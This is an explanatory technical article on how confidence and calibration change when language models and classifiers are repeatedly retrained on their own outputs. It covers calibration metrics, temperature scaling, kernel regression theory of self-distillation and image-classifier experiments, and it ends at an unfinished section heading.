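# How confidence and calibration change over repeated rounds of self-training

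## Self-training rounds and how confidence is measured

Self-training means training a model on outputs that the model itself, or an earlier version of it, produced. Some developers of large language models do this deliberately, because a model's own answers cost less than human labels and further training on them can make the model better. They also do it by accident whenever they train on recent text from the web, as Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026). The process can repeat with the newly trained model. Each cycle of producing outputs with the current model and training the next model on them is called a round, or generation, and the starting model is round 0.

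A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. A model is well calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Repeated self-training could plausibly improve or worsen calibration. A model that learns from its own answers may become more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones. But if the rounds also raise accuracy, or if the model was underconfident at round 0, the same rise in confidence may improve calibration, at least for a while. The direction depends on the design of the loop and, to a surprising degree, on how the experimenter measures confidence.

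### The loop and its variants

In every version of self-training, the current model produces outputs for a set of inputs, a filter may discard some of them, and training on the rest yields the next model. Sumit and colleagues use one of the simplest loops. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, answers 3,000 trivia questions, they fine-tune it on all 3,000 answers whether right or wrong, and the resulting model answers the same questions again. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) study a loop based on STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes several solutions to each mathematics problem, and only solutions that reach the known correct answer are used for training. The two procedures look similar in code, but only the STaR loop uses information from outside the model, because it checks solutions against known answers.

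Confidence also depends on whether the training target is soft or hard. Suppose the current model gives options A, B and C the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A soft target is this whole distribution, and a student that matches it exactly also gives A a probability of 0.7. A hard target is a single label or sampled answer. If the loop picks A, the usual training loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target) keeps falling until the probability of A reaches 1. A loop that samples its hard targets will sometimes draw B or C too, which weakens the pull towards A. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues describe the same rise in confidence in ordinary supervised training in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Once an image classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one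 of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test data was getting worse, so further training can improve accuracy while making the probabilities less reliable.

Some self-training methods don't filter the model's answers, some check them against the ground truth, and others filter using only the model's own output, such as by keeping the majority answer among several samples or the answers with the highest confidence. Yeom and colleagues regard filtering against the ground truth as the root of overconfidence in STaR, because the model trains only on correct reasoning and is never exposed to the boundary between correct and incorrect paths.

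Two more choices concern what carries over between rounds. The first is whether the generated data replaces all the original data or is mixed with some of it. Full replacement is the classic setting for model collapse, in which recursive training makes a model lose rare outputs and eventually quality. Sumit and colleagues test a mixed version in which reference answers replace half of each round's generated ones. The second choice is whether each round starts from the base model or from the previous round's model. Earlier rounds affect a model trained from the base only through the data, while continuing from the previous model also keeps their weight changes and adds to them. Sumit and colleagues continue from the previous model, as do Yeom and colleagues.

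### Four ways of reading confidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the most direct measure of its confidence is the probability it gives its answer. This works best for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on such questions when the prompt listed the lettered options. Without listed options, probability splits among different wordings of the same correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For free-text answers, researchers must combine the probabilities of several tokens, often with a geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower just because of their length.

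Alternatively one can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability of "True" at this point P(True). Yeom and colleagues use "yes" and "no" and normalise over the two:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for a percentage along with its answer, which requires no access to its probabilities. The stated percentage is often uninformative, though. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, whether or not they are right. Another method, which doesn't require the model to state its confidence, is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how many agree. If seven out of ten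 agree, the confidence in the majority answer is 0.7.

The names of these methods don't reliably show how confidence is measured. Yeom and colleagues call their yes-probability "verbalized confidence", a term others usually reserve for a stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "self-consistency" for a measure that picks the answer by majority vote but calculates confidence by averaging the numbers stated in the majority's samples.

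In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how the prompt affects measured confidence, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. When the answer followed a bare question, mean confidence was 0.149, and confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. When it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, mean confidence was 0.732, and confidence was above accuracy in all 20. The same answers therefore count as underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. The ranking of the answers by confidence also changed, so a simple shift of scale cannot explain the difference.

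Measured calibration also depends on which confidence signal is used. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The calibration error is 0.576 when confidence comes from the summed log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and 0.383 when it comes from their average. Asking the model to verify its answer gives 0.320 or 0.339, depending on the wording. There may be no single best signal. On 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement between sampled answers correlated best with correctness, while stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer. With so few questions the intervals are wide, so I would not rely on this ranking.

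Self-training is another reason to test whether a finding about one measure of confidence extends to others, rather than assume it does. Training on answers directly changes the probabilities of answer tokens. It affects a written percentage, or the probability of "yes" after "is this correct?", only indirectly, through weights that the tasks share. Repeated rounds might therefore sharpen the option probabilities considerably while a stated number, already near its maximum, hardly moves.

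### Level and ranking

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as the condition that, among all predictions with confidence $p$, the fraction $p$ is correct, for every $p$ between 0 and 1. The crudest summary of a departure from it is the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap, most studies report the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

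$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence in bin $m$. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so their values are not strictly comparable.

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 50 with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.7. If 35 answers in the first group and 25 in the second are correct, the groups' accuracies are 0.7 and 0.5. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20.

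Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and nothing above measures it. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, which gives 2,400 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 35 × 25 = 875 pairs, and 1,150 pairs are ties. AUROC is therefore (875 + 1,150/2)/2,400, or about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for chance.

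The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The following table shows how each measure changes when only the confidences change.

| Confidence of the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.270 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 and 0.85 | 0.315 | 0.330 | 0.60 |
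| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Raising or lowering both confidences changes ECE a lot but doesn't change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The last row has the same perfect ECE as the row above it, even though its confidences are useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Only AUROC and the Brier score are worse in the last row.

In practice, too, one measure can improve while others worsen. Yeom and colleagues trained Qwen-3-1.7B for three rounds with their own method, which adds practice at judging whether solutions are correct. AUROC rose from 0.408, worse than chance, to 0.637, which means the model became much better at telling its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Over the same training, ECE worsened from 0.101 to 0.297 and the Brier score from 0.255 to 0.323. Anyone who looked at ECE alone would miss the improvement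 and conclude that the training had failed.

### Temperature and entropy

Much of that damage was a matter of level, and there is a standard repair for it. A classifier turns raw scores, or logits, $z_k$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling fits $T$ after training by minimising the cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. A value above 1 softens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them. The most probable option stays the most probable, so accuracy does not change. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. It lowered the ECE of the Qwen-3-1.7B model above to 0.079, close to the 0.074 that the base model reached with the same treatment.

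A single temperature can't always correct every confidence level. If every question in the worked example had just two options, a temperature of about 2.6 would lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.7, matching the accuracy, but it would lower 0.7 only to 0.58, where the accuracy is 0.5. The ECE would fall from 0.20 to 0.04, but no lower.

Papers also disagree somewhat about whether temperature affects ranking. Yeom and colleagues describe AUROC as invariant to temperature, while Sumit and colleagues warn that a temperature may not preserve the order of confidences across questions. Each statement is right for the definition of confidence its paper uses. With two options, yes and no, a higher temperature pulls every confidence towards 0.5 but keeps their order. With four options, the order can change. For example, if one question has probabilities 0.60, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 (rounded) and another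 has 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the leading probabilities to 0.41 and 0.53, so the second question now ranks higher.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without reference to the truth:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 1.39 nats, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 nats, and certainty has an entropy of zero. Sharpening is a fall in the entropy of a model's outputs from one round to the next. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that entropy rises with temperature in any classifier, but disputes the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's text more diverse. Entropy is easy to track across rounds of self-training because it needs no labels, but it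 does not measure calibration. A model that is always certain and always right has zero entropy and no calibration error, and sharpening is harmful only if confidence rises above accuracy.

### How a gain becomes a loss

In an invented example, a model starts with a mean confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.60, and each round of self-training adds 0.06 to confidence and 0.02 to accuracy. For simplicity, all answers within a round have the same confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simplification. If the shared confidence is $q$ and the accuracy is $a$, the ECE is $|a - q|$ and the Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$.

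| Round | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.02 | 0.02 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.68 | +0.06 | 0.06 | 0.221 |

Miscalibration shrinks and then grows, even though the training stays the same. An experimenter would therefore conclude that self-training improves calibration if they stopped after round 2, but that it worsens calibration if they compared rounds 3 and 4. The signed gap rises steadily by 0.04 per round and crosses zero halfway between rounds 2 and 3. The Brier score improves throughout because the gain in accuracy outweighs the growing overconfidence.

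The crossing depends on the model's initial calibration. Had the model begun 0.10 overconfident, the same training would have made its calibration worse from the first round. If accuracy rose faster than confidence, calibration would improve for an overconfident model and worsen for an underconfident one. To separate the effect of training from the model's initial calibration, one can calibrate the round 0 model with a temperature, keep that temperature fixed, and measure the signed gap in a later round. This gap is the calibration drift.

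Changing accuracy complicates the comparison in another way. Yang and colleagues argue that a more accurate model can have a lower ECE without assigning its confidence any better, and they propose reweighting one model's correct and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the other's. They are concerned with comparing different models, but two rounds of a loop are different models too. In the invented example, round 4 has a lower ECE than round 0, 0.06 against 0.10. Reweighted to round 0's accuracy of 0.60, round 4 would have an ECE of 0.14, which is worse than round 0's. The reweighted figure isolates the change in confidence, but someone relying on the round-4 model still faces a gap of 0.06, because the additional correct answers are real.

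## Kernel and linear regression refitted to their own predictions

Further rounds of self-training change a model only when the student doesn't match its teacher's soft targets exactly. Real students don't, and regression is simple enough to show why. The fitting procedure produces simpler functions that don't fit the targets exactly, and it does this again in every round. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) gave what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of this loop. They study self-distillation in its purest form, where the student has the same architecture and training inputs as its teacher, and only round 0 uses the original labels.

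### What one fit does

The starting point is a set of $n$ training examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a numerical label $y_i$. Among all functions whose mean squared error on the labels is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$, the fit picks the one with the smallest penalty $R(f)$:

$$\min_f R(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 \le \epsilon$$

The penalty $R(f)$ is zero only when $f$ is zero everywhere. One example is the integral of the squared second derivative, for functions fixed at zero at both ends of an interval. This integral is large for wiggly functions. Minimising the mean squared error plus $c\,R(f)$ gives the same solution if $c$ is chosen so that the error equals $\epsilon$. This form is kernel ridge regression, and a larger $c$ gives a smoother fit.

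On the training inputs, the fitted values are $G(G + cI)^{-1}y$. The kernel matrix $G$ has one row and one column per training example, and its entries depend on the inputs and on the choice of penalty. Each eigenvector of $G$ is a pattern of values across the training set, and its eigenvalue $d$ measures how cheap that pattern is under the penalty. Smooth patterns typically have large eigenvalues and jagged ones small eigenvalues. If $z_t$ is the component of round $t$'s targets along an eigenvector, the fit simply multiplies it:

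$$z_{t+1} = \frac{d}{c_t + d}\, z_t$$

The result is the target for the next round, so the factors multiply. Since $c_t$ is positive, every component shrinks, and those with the smallest eigenvalues shrink fastest. The table below gives the fraction of the original target that remains for three eigenvalues, with $c$ held at 0.1.

| Number of fits | $d = 1$ | $d = 0.1$ | $d = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
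| 1 (round 0) | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 2 (round 1) | 0.826 | 0.25 | 0.0083 |
| 3 (round 2) | 0.751 | 0.125 | 0.00075 |
| 10 (round 9) | 0.386 | 0.001 | about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |

### Why the solution ends at zero

With a fixed $c$, the components approach zero without ever reaching it. Mobahi and colleagues hold the tolerance fixed instead, because in practice people often train until the loss reaches a chosen level. The error that a fit leaves along one eigenvector is $z\,c/(c+d)$, so $c$ must satisfy

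$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(z_i\,\frac{c}{c + d_i}\right)^2 = \epsilon$$

The targets get smaller every round while the permitted error stays the same, and only a larger $c$ can produce the same error from smaller targets. This equation has no closed-form solution for $c$, but Mobahi and colleagues bound it from both sides:

$$\frac{d_{\min}\sqrt{n\epsilon}}{\|z\| - \sqrt{n\epsilon}} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{d_{\max}\sqrt{n\epsilon}}{\|z\| - \sqrt{n\epsilon}}$$

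Both bounds go to infinity as the length of the target vector, $\|z\|$, falls towards $\sqrt{n\epsilon}$. Once it reaches that length, the zero function is within the tolerance and has the lowest penalty of all functions, so it is the solution. Every later round then has all-zero targets and returns the zero function again.

Suppose the three eigenvalues are those in the table above, the original targets have components 3, 1 and 1, and the tolerance is about 0.38, which makes $c$ equal to 0.1 in round 0.

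| Round | $c$ | Prediction, $d = 1$ | $d = 0.1$ | $d = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 0.076 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.68 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three fits, the largest component keeps 23% of its size here, compared with 75% when $c$ was fixed. The next round removes the rest.

Mobahi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of rounds before this collapse. Let $\rho = \|y\|/\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ be the length of the original label vector relative to the tolerance, and let $\kappa = d_{\max}/d_{\min}$. The loop then has at least

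$$\frac{\rho - 1}{\kappa}$$

rounds with a nonzero solution. This bound can be very loose. In the example $\rho$ is 3.09 and $\kappa$ is 100, so it guarantees only 0.02 of a round. A simpler argument gives a better one. Every fit uses up its whole tolerance, so the target vector moves by exactly $\sqrt{n\epsilon}$ per round and cannot shorten by more than that. Collapse therefore takes at least $\rho - 1$ rounds, whatever the kernel. There is an upper limit too. No component changes sign as it shrinks, which means that the squared length falls by at least $n\epsilon$ per round, and the solution must be zero by the first round at or after $\rho^2 - 1$. In the example these limits put the collapse between rounds 3 and 9, and it comes in round 3.

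### Less overfitting, then underfitting

Self-distillation can help even though every component eventually disappears, because signal and noise are usually distributed differently over the eigenvectors. A smooth function lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while independent label noise spreads evenly over all of them. The early rounds mainly remove components with small eigenvalues, which contain a lot of noise and little signal.

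We can calculate the effect from the fixed-$c$ table. Suppose the true signal is 3 along the eigenvector with $d = 1$ and zero along the other two, and noise with variance 1 affects all three. If a fraction $b$ of a component remains, the expected squared error along it is $(1-b)^2 \times \text{signal}^2 + b^2 \times \text{noise variance}$. Summed over the three directions, this error is 1.16 in round 0, 1.02 in round 1, 1.14 in round 2 and 1.37 in round 3. By round 9 it is 3.55, and it tends to 9 as the last of the signal disappears. In this example, one round of self-distillation helps, two rounds leave only a small gain over round 0, and from the third round on the model is worse than the original.

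Mobahi and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with eleven samples of a sine wave, using a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.04. Refitting first brings the curve closer to the sine wave and then flattens it, and the solution collapses after round 3.

In their main theorem, Mobahi and colleagues take any two components with different eigenvalues and divide the fraction that remains of the one with the larger eigenvalue by the fraction that remains of the other. As long as their guarantee against collapse holds, this ratio has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In the fixed-$c$ table, the ratio between $d = 1$ and $d = 0.1$ is 1.8 after one fit, 6 after three and about 395 after ten. The solution thus depends on fewer and fewer patterns, which they call sparsification, although no coefficient becomes exactly zero before the collapse.

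Mobahi and colleagues argue that self-distillation differs from stopping training early. Stopping early, in the sense of accepting a larger error, amounts to a single fit with a larger $c$. In a single fit, the ratio between two components can never exceed the ratio of their eigenvalues (10 in this example), however large $c$ becomes, but repeated fits have no such limit.

The whole sequence is still equivalent to one ordinary fit, but with a different kernel. With $c_0$ as the penalty in that single fit, $t$ rounds after the first fit have the same effect as replacing each eigenvalue $d$ by

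$$d^\dagger = \frac{c_0}{\prod_{i=0}^{t}(d + c_i)/d^{\,t+1} - 1}$$

In the fixed-$c$ example, three fits with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 give the same result as one fit with eigenvalues 0.30 and 0.014. The extra rounds add no information about the task, and they help only if the original penalty was too weak for the noise in the labels.

Mobahi and colleagues prove that a smaller tolerance guarantees more rounds and gives a sparser solution by the end of them. But at a tolerance of exactly zero, the model reproduces its labels, so the next round has the same targets and nothing changes.

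### Tests on image classifiers

The theory applies only approximately to neural networks. Very wide networks trained with squared error behave like kernel regression, with a kernel set by the architecture, but ordinary networks are not that wide. Mobahi and colleagues therefore ran the loop on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. Each round trained for up to 64,000 steps with a small penalty on the weights, and the loop continued for more than ten rounds. Every plotted curve averages ten runs of the loop, each starting from random weights.

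Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds. Test accuracy rose at first and then declined, as the theory predicts. This happened with both squared error and cross-entropy, although the theory does not cover cross-entropy. A smaller test with another architecture, VGG-16, on CIFAR-100 gave similar results. Mobahi and colleagues believe they were the first to observe the decline, since earlier experiments stopped after one or two rounds. They plot the accuracies but give no table, so the shape of the change is clearer than its size.

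They also compared self-distillation with early stopping. At the end of each round they recorded the model's loss on the original labels, then trained new models from scratch and stopped them at the same losses. The new models' test accuracies differed from those of the self-distilled models, which suggests that self-distillation does more than make a model fit the labels less closely.

### Keeping the original labels in the loop

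The collapse to zero depends on discarding the labels after round 0. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, train each student on a mixture instead, with weight $\alpha$ on the original labels and $1 - \alpha$ on the previous model's predictions. They keep the penalty $c$ fixed. If $S = G(G + cI)^{-1}$ stands for one fit, the predictions after $m$ fits are

$$\hat{y}_m = \left[\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(1-\alpha)^{i-1}S^i + (1-\alpha)^{m-1}S^m\right]y$$

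This formula is for a constant $\alpha$, and their general version allows a different weight in each round. The coefficients in the bracket add up to 1, so the mixed loop predicts a weighted average of what pure self-distillation would predict after 1, 2, …, $m$ fits. Anyone who has calculated $S$ for the first fit can compute every later round's predictions without retraining.

When $\alpha$ is above zero, the early fits keep their weight in this average for ever, and the predictions converge to

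$$\hat{y}_\infty = G\left(G + \frac{c}{\alpha}I\right)^{-1}y$$

This is an ordinary ridge fit to the original labels with the penalty multiplied by $1/\alpha$. For $c = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the fractions that remain in the three directions of the earlier example converge to 0.71, 0.2 and 0.024. After ten fits, the largest component has 72% of its original size, compared with 39% in the pure loop. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the expected error in that example converges to 1.06, whereas pure self-distillation ends at 9. A single fit with a better-chosen penalty would give the same predictions as the limit, so an endless loop with a constant weight achieves little.

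Labels also protect against collapse when the tolerance is fixed. Borup and Andersen show that the zero function cannot satisfy the constraint if the mean squared label exceeds $\epsilon/\alpha$. The components with small eigenvalues need not keep shrinking relative to the others, because the labels reintroduce every component in each round.

Borup and Andersen trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9, and repeated every chain four times. For $\alpha$ up to 0.4, accuracy generally dropped with further distillation. Above 0.4 it generally improved, though the gains became smaller as $\alpha$ approached 1, and they judged 0.5 to 0.7 the best range. The starting model probably explains why they saw a decline at low $\alpha$ where Mobahi and colleagues saw an initial rise. Borup and Andersen trained for only 75 passes through the data, which by their account was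 too short to overfit, so stronger regularisation had less to correct. The round at which self-distillation begins to do harm therefore depends on how much the round 0 model overfits as well as on the loop.

### Several rounds with tuned weights

With one penalty and one constant mixing weight, the loop can only shrink the components in a fixed pattern. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) ask how much the loop can improve if each round has its own weight, chosen to minimise the final model's error. They study linear regression and measure excess risk, the expected squared error beyond the noise that no model can predict.

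The ideal fraction to keep along each direction is the squared signal divided by the sum of the squared signal and the noise variance. In the three-direction example, this is 9/10 for $d = 1$ and zero for the others, which gives an error of 0.90. The best single ridge fit has an error of 1.06, because a penalty small enough to preserve the first component also keeps noise from the second. Each further round of self-distillation adds another power of $d/(c+d)$ with its own adjustable coefficient. If the data matrix has rank $r$, so that the inputs vary in $r$ independent directions, Pareek and colleagues prove that $r$ rounds are enough to reach the ideal fraction in every direction, provided no two singular values are equal.

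For some problems the gain is large. The paper constructs a family of problems with noise variance $\sigma^2$, $n$ examples and rank $r$, in which $r$ tuned rounds have an excess risk of at most $\sigma^2/n$, while ridge regression has at least $0.98\,r\sigma^2/n$ for every choice of penalty. The rank can equal the input dimension, so the excess risk can fall by a factor almost as large as the number of input variables. The lower bound for a single tuned round also grows in proportion to $r$, but it contains a factor of about 1/517, so it proves an advantage for further rounds only when the rank exceeds about 517.

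The construction also requires the true coefficients to lie entirely along one eigenvector. Pareek and colleagues show that if the coefficients instead have equal components along every eigenvector, no number of rounds improves on the best ridge fit. The same is true if all the singular values are equal, because repeated fitting then treats every direction the same.

The results on real data are similarly mixed. On the Air Quality dataset from the UCI repository, the mean squared error was 2.01 for tuned ridge regression, 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. Two rounds also beat both ridge regression and a single round on a dataset of aerofoil noise, but self-distillation gave no improvement on a dataset of household energy use.

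In the Air Quality result, the best weight on the previous model's predictions for the second student was −16.2, which leaves 17.2 for the original labels. A negative weight pushes the new targets away from the predictions, so this student barely imitates its teacher. Pareek and colleagues also choose the weights using labelled validation data. In theory, such tuning can always prevent an extra round from doing harm, because a suitable weight makes the longer procedure identical to the shorter one. That guarantee does not apply to a loop that trains only on its own predictions.

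*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that one round with the best weight strictly improves on the ridge teacher at every penalty where a small change in the penalty would change the risk. The best weight on the teacher's predictions is positive, meaning the student should partly imitate the teacher, if a larger penalty would reduce the teacher's risk, and negative if a larger penalty would increase it. In the three-direction example, the best ridge penalty is about 0.19, so imitation helps when the teacher was fitted with a penalty of 0.1. When the teacher was fitted with 0.2, a round of pure imitation raises the error from 1.06 to 1.33.

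*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) studies methods that, like ridge regression, rescale the components of the data along each eigenvector. Self-distillation with enough rounds achieves the lowest risk of any such method, and fewer rounds cannot match it. But the optimal sequence uses different penalties in different rounds, and all but one of them are negative. A negative penalty enlarges components that a positive one would shrink. The optimal sequence therefore differs greatly from repeated refitting with the same small positive penalty.

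### From shrinking scores to confidence

Mobahi and colleagues apply their analysis to classification by giving the model one output per class, with a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If we read these outputs as probabilities, shrinkage lowers confidence, whereas we might expect repeated training on hard targets to raise it.

A two-class example shows how an overconfident model could become better calibrated for a few rounds and then increasingly underconfident. The labels are +1 and −1, the sign of the score $s$ determines the answer, and the confidence is $(1 + |s|)/2$. Suppose that all the scores lie along the eigenvector with $d = 1$, that $c$ stays at 0.1, and that 85% of the answers are correct. Shrinking a score does not change its sign, so accuracy stays at 0.85. Mean confidence is 0.95 in round 0, 0.88 in round 2, 0.84 in round 3 and 0.69 in round 9. The signed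 gap between confidence and accuracy therefore falls from +0.10 to −0.16, crossing zero between rounds 2 and 3.

The theorem concerns squared error and does not cover accuracy, so it does not establish that real classifiers behave this way. When the scores combine many eigenvectors, unequal shrinkage can change which class has the highest score, so accuracy can change along with confidence and the signed gap could move in either direction. The collapse to zero also cannot carry over literally to a network that ends in a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, because its outputs always add up to 1. The nearest equivalent would be logits that shrink to zero, which give every class the same probability. Mobahi and colleagues and Borup and Andersen track accuracy in their network experiments but do not report calibration error, so these experiments cannot settle the question.

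The argument that confidence falls also depends on soft targets. If the loop replaced a score of 0.91 with a label of 1 before the next fit, that fit would again start from a full-sized target, and the shrinkage could not accumulate. Mobahi and colleagues also ran a version with hard labels, using the teacher's most probable class as the student's label. Their models fitted the training data almost perfectly, so only a small fraction of the labels changed between rounds. Test accuracy still improved, which surprised them. They suggest a connection with learning from noisy labels, where a model's own predictions can correct some mistakes in its training data.

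## Classifiers retrained on their own predictions over several generations

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) tried self-distillation on image classifiers in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, two years before Mobahi and colleagues analysed it in theory. Each student started from new random weights, learned to match its teacher's output probabilities and then became the teacher for the next student. To the researchers' surprise, most students made fewer errors than their teachers.

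### Where accuracy stops rising

The longest chains had three rounds after the original teacher. They used CIFAR-100 images and four sizes of DenseNet, an architecture in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Size of network | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 |
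| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 |
| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | not run |

The first round lowered the error of all four networks, by 0.64 to 1.07 percentage points. Later rounds had mixed effects, and Furlanello and colleagues say that the gains "saturate after a few generations". It is hard to tell which round is the last useful one, because random variation can be as large as the changes in error. Two first-round students of the smallest network, trained from the same teacher with different random seeds, had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, a single round slightly raised the largest DenseNet's error, from 3.37% to 3.54%.

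Furlanello and colleagues also tested which part of the teacher's output helps. They kept the teacher's highest probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes, which destroys the information about which classes resemble each other but keeps the entropy of the targets the same. All four students still beat their teachers, by 0.26 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.80 to 1.30 points for students trained on the unshuffled probabilities. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from how certain the target is for each image. The experiments did not measure calibration.

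### Targets that become less certain

Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, built an explanation on the teacher's certainty. They ran ten generations of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100, using only the previous model's probabilities as targets. At each generation they measured two properties of the teacher's predictions on the training images. The first is the average entropy. The second, which they call confidence diversity, describes how much the probability of the true class varies from image to image. If $C$ is that probability and $p_C$ its density over the training set, confidence diversity is the differential entropy

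$$h(C) = -\int p_C(c)\ln p_C(c)\,dc$$

Two teachers can have the same average entropy but differ in how their confidence varies across images. One might give the true class a probability of 0.8 for every image, while the other gives 0.99 for typical images and much less for ambiguous ones, so only the second teacher's predictions show the student which images are ambiguous.

Zhang and Sabuncu argue that both properties should grow over the generations. A teacher usually gives the true class most of the probability, and if training stops early, the student is somewhat less certain than its teacher. The next student therefore trains on softer targets. This resembles label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class to slightly below 1, but the amount of smoothing differs between images.

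In their experiment, both entropies rose over the ten generations, and test accuracy generally rose too. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the true labels, fell on the test images. Zhang and Sabuncu take this as a sign of better calibration, but NLL also falls when a model gets more answers right. They plot these quantities without giving the values, and they don't report ECE for each generation. They also measured the entropies on images the chain had trained on, so the results do not directly show how confidence changed on new images.

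A second experiment suggests that the repetition is unnecessary. Zhang and Sabuncu trained one generation of students from a single teacher, using different temperatures to soften the teacher's probabilities. With a well-chosen temperature, one student was considerably more accurate than any model in the ten-generation chain. Average entropy kept increasing with the temperature, while confidence diversity levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5, close to where accuracy stopped improving. They conclude that a long chain is an inefficient way to soften and diversify the targets.

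The evidence that diversity causes the gain is weaker, because a higher temperature changes both properties at once. A more direct test varied the amount of label smoothing from image to image without a separate teacher. Giving more smoothing to images that were harder for the model usually beat uniform smoothing, but assigning the amounts at random brought no significant improvement. Variation in the targets evidently helps only when it follows the difficulty of the images.

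### How a temperature changes the student's calibration

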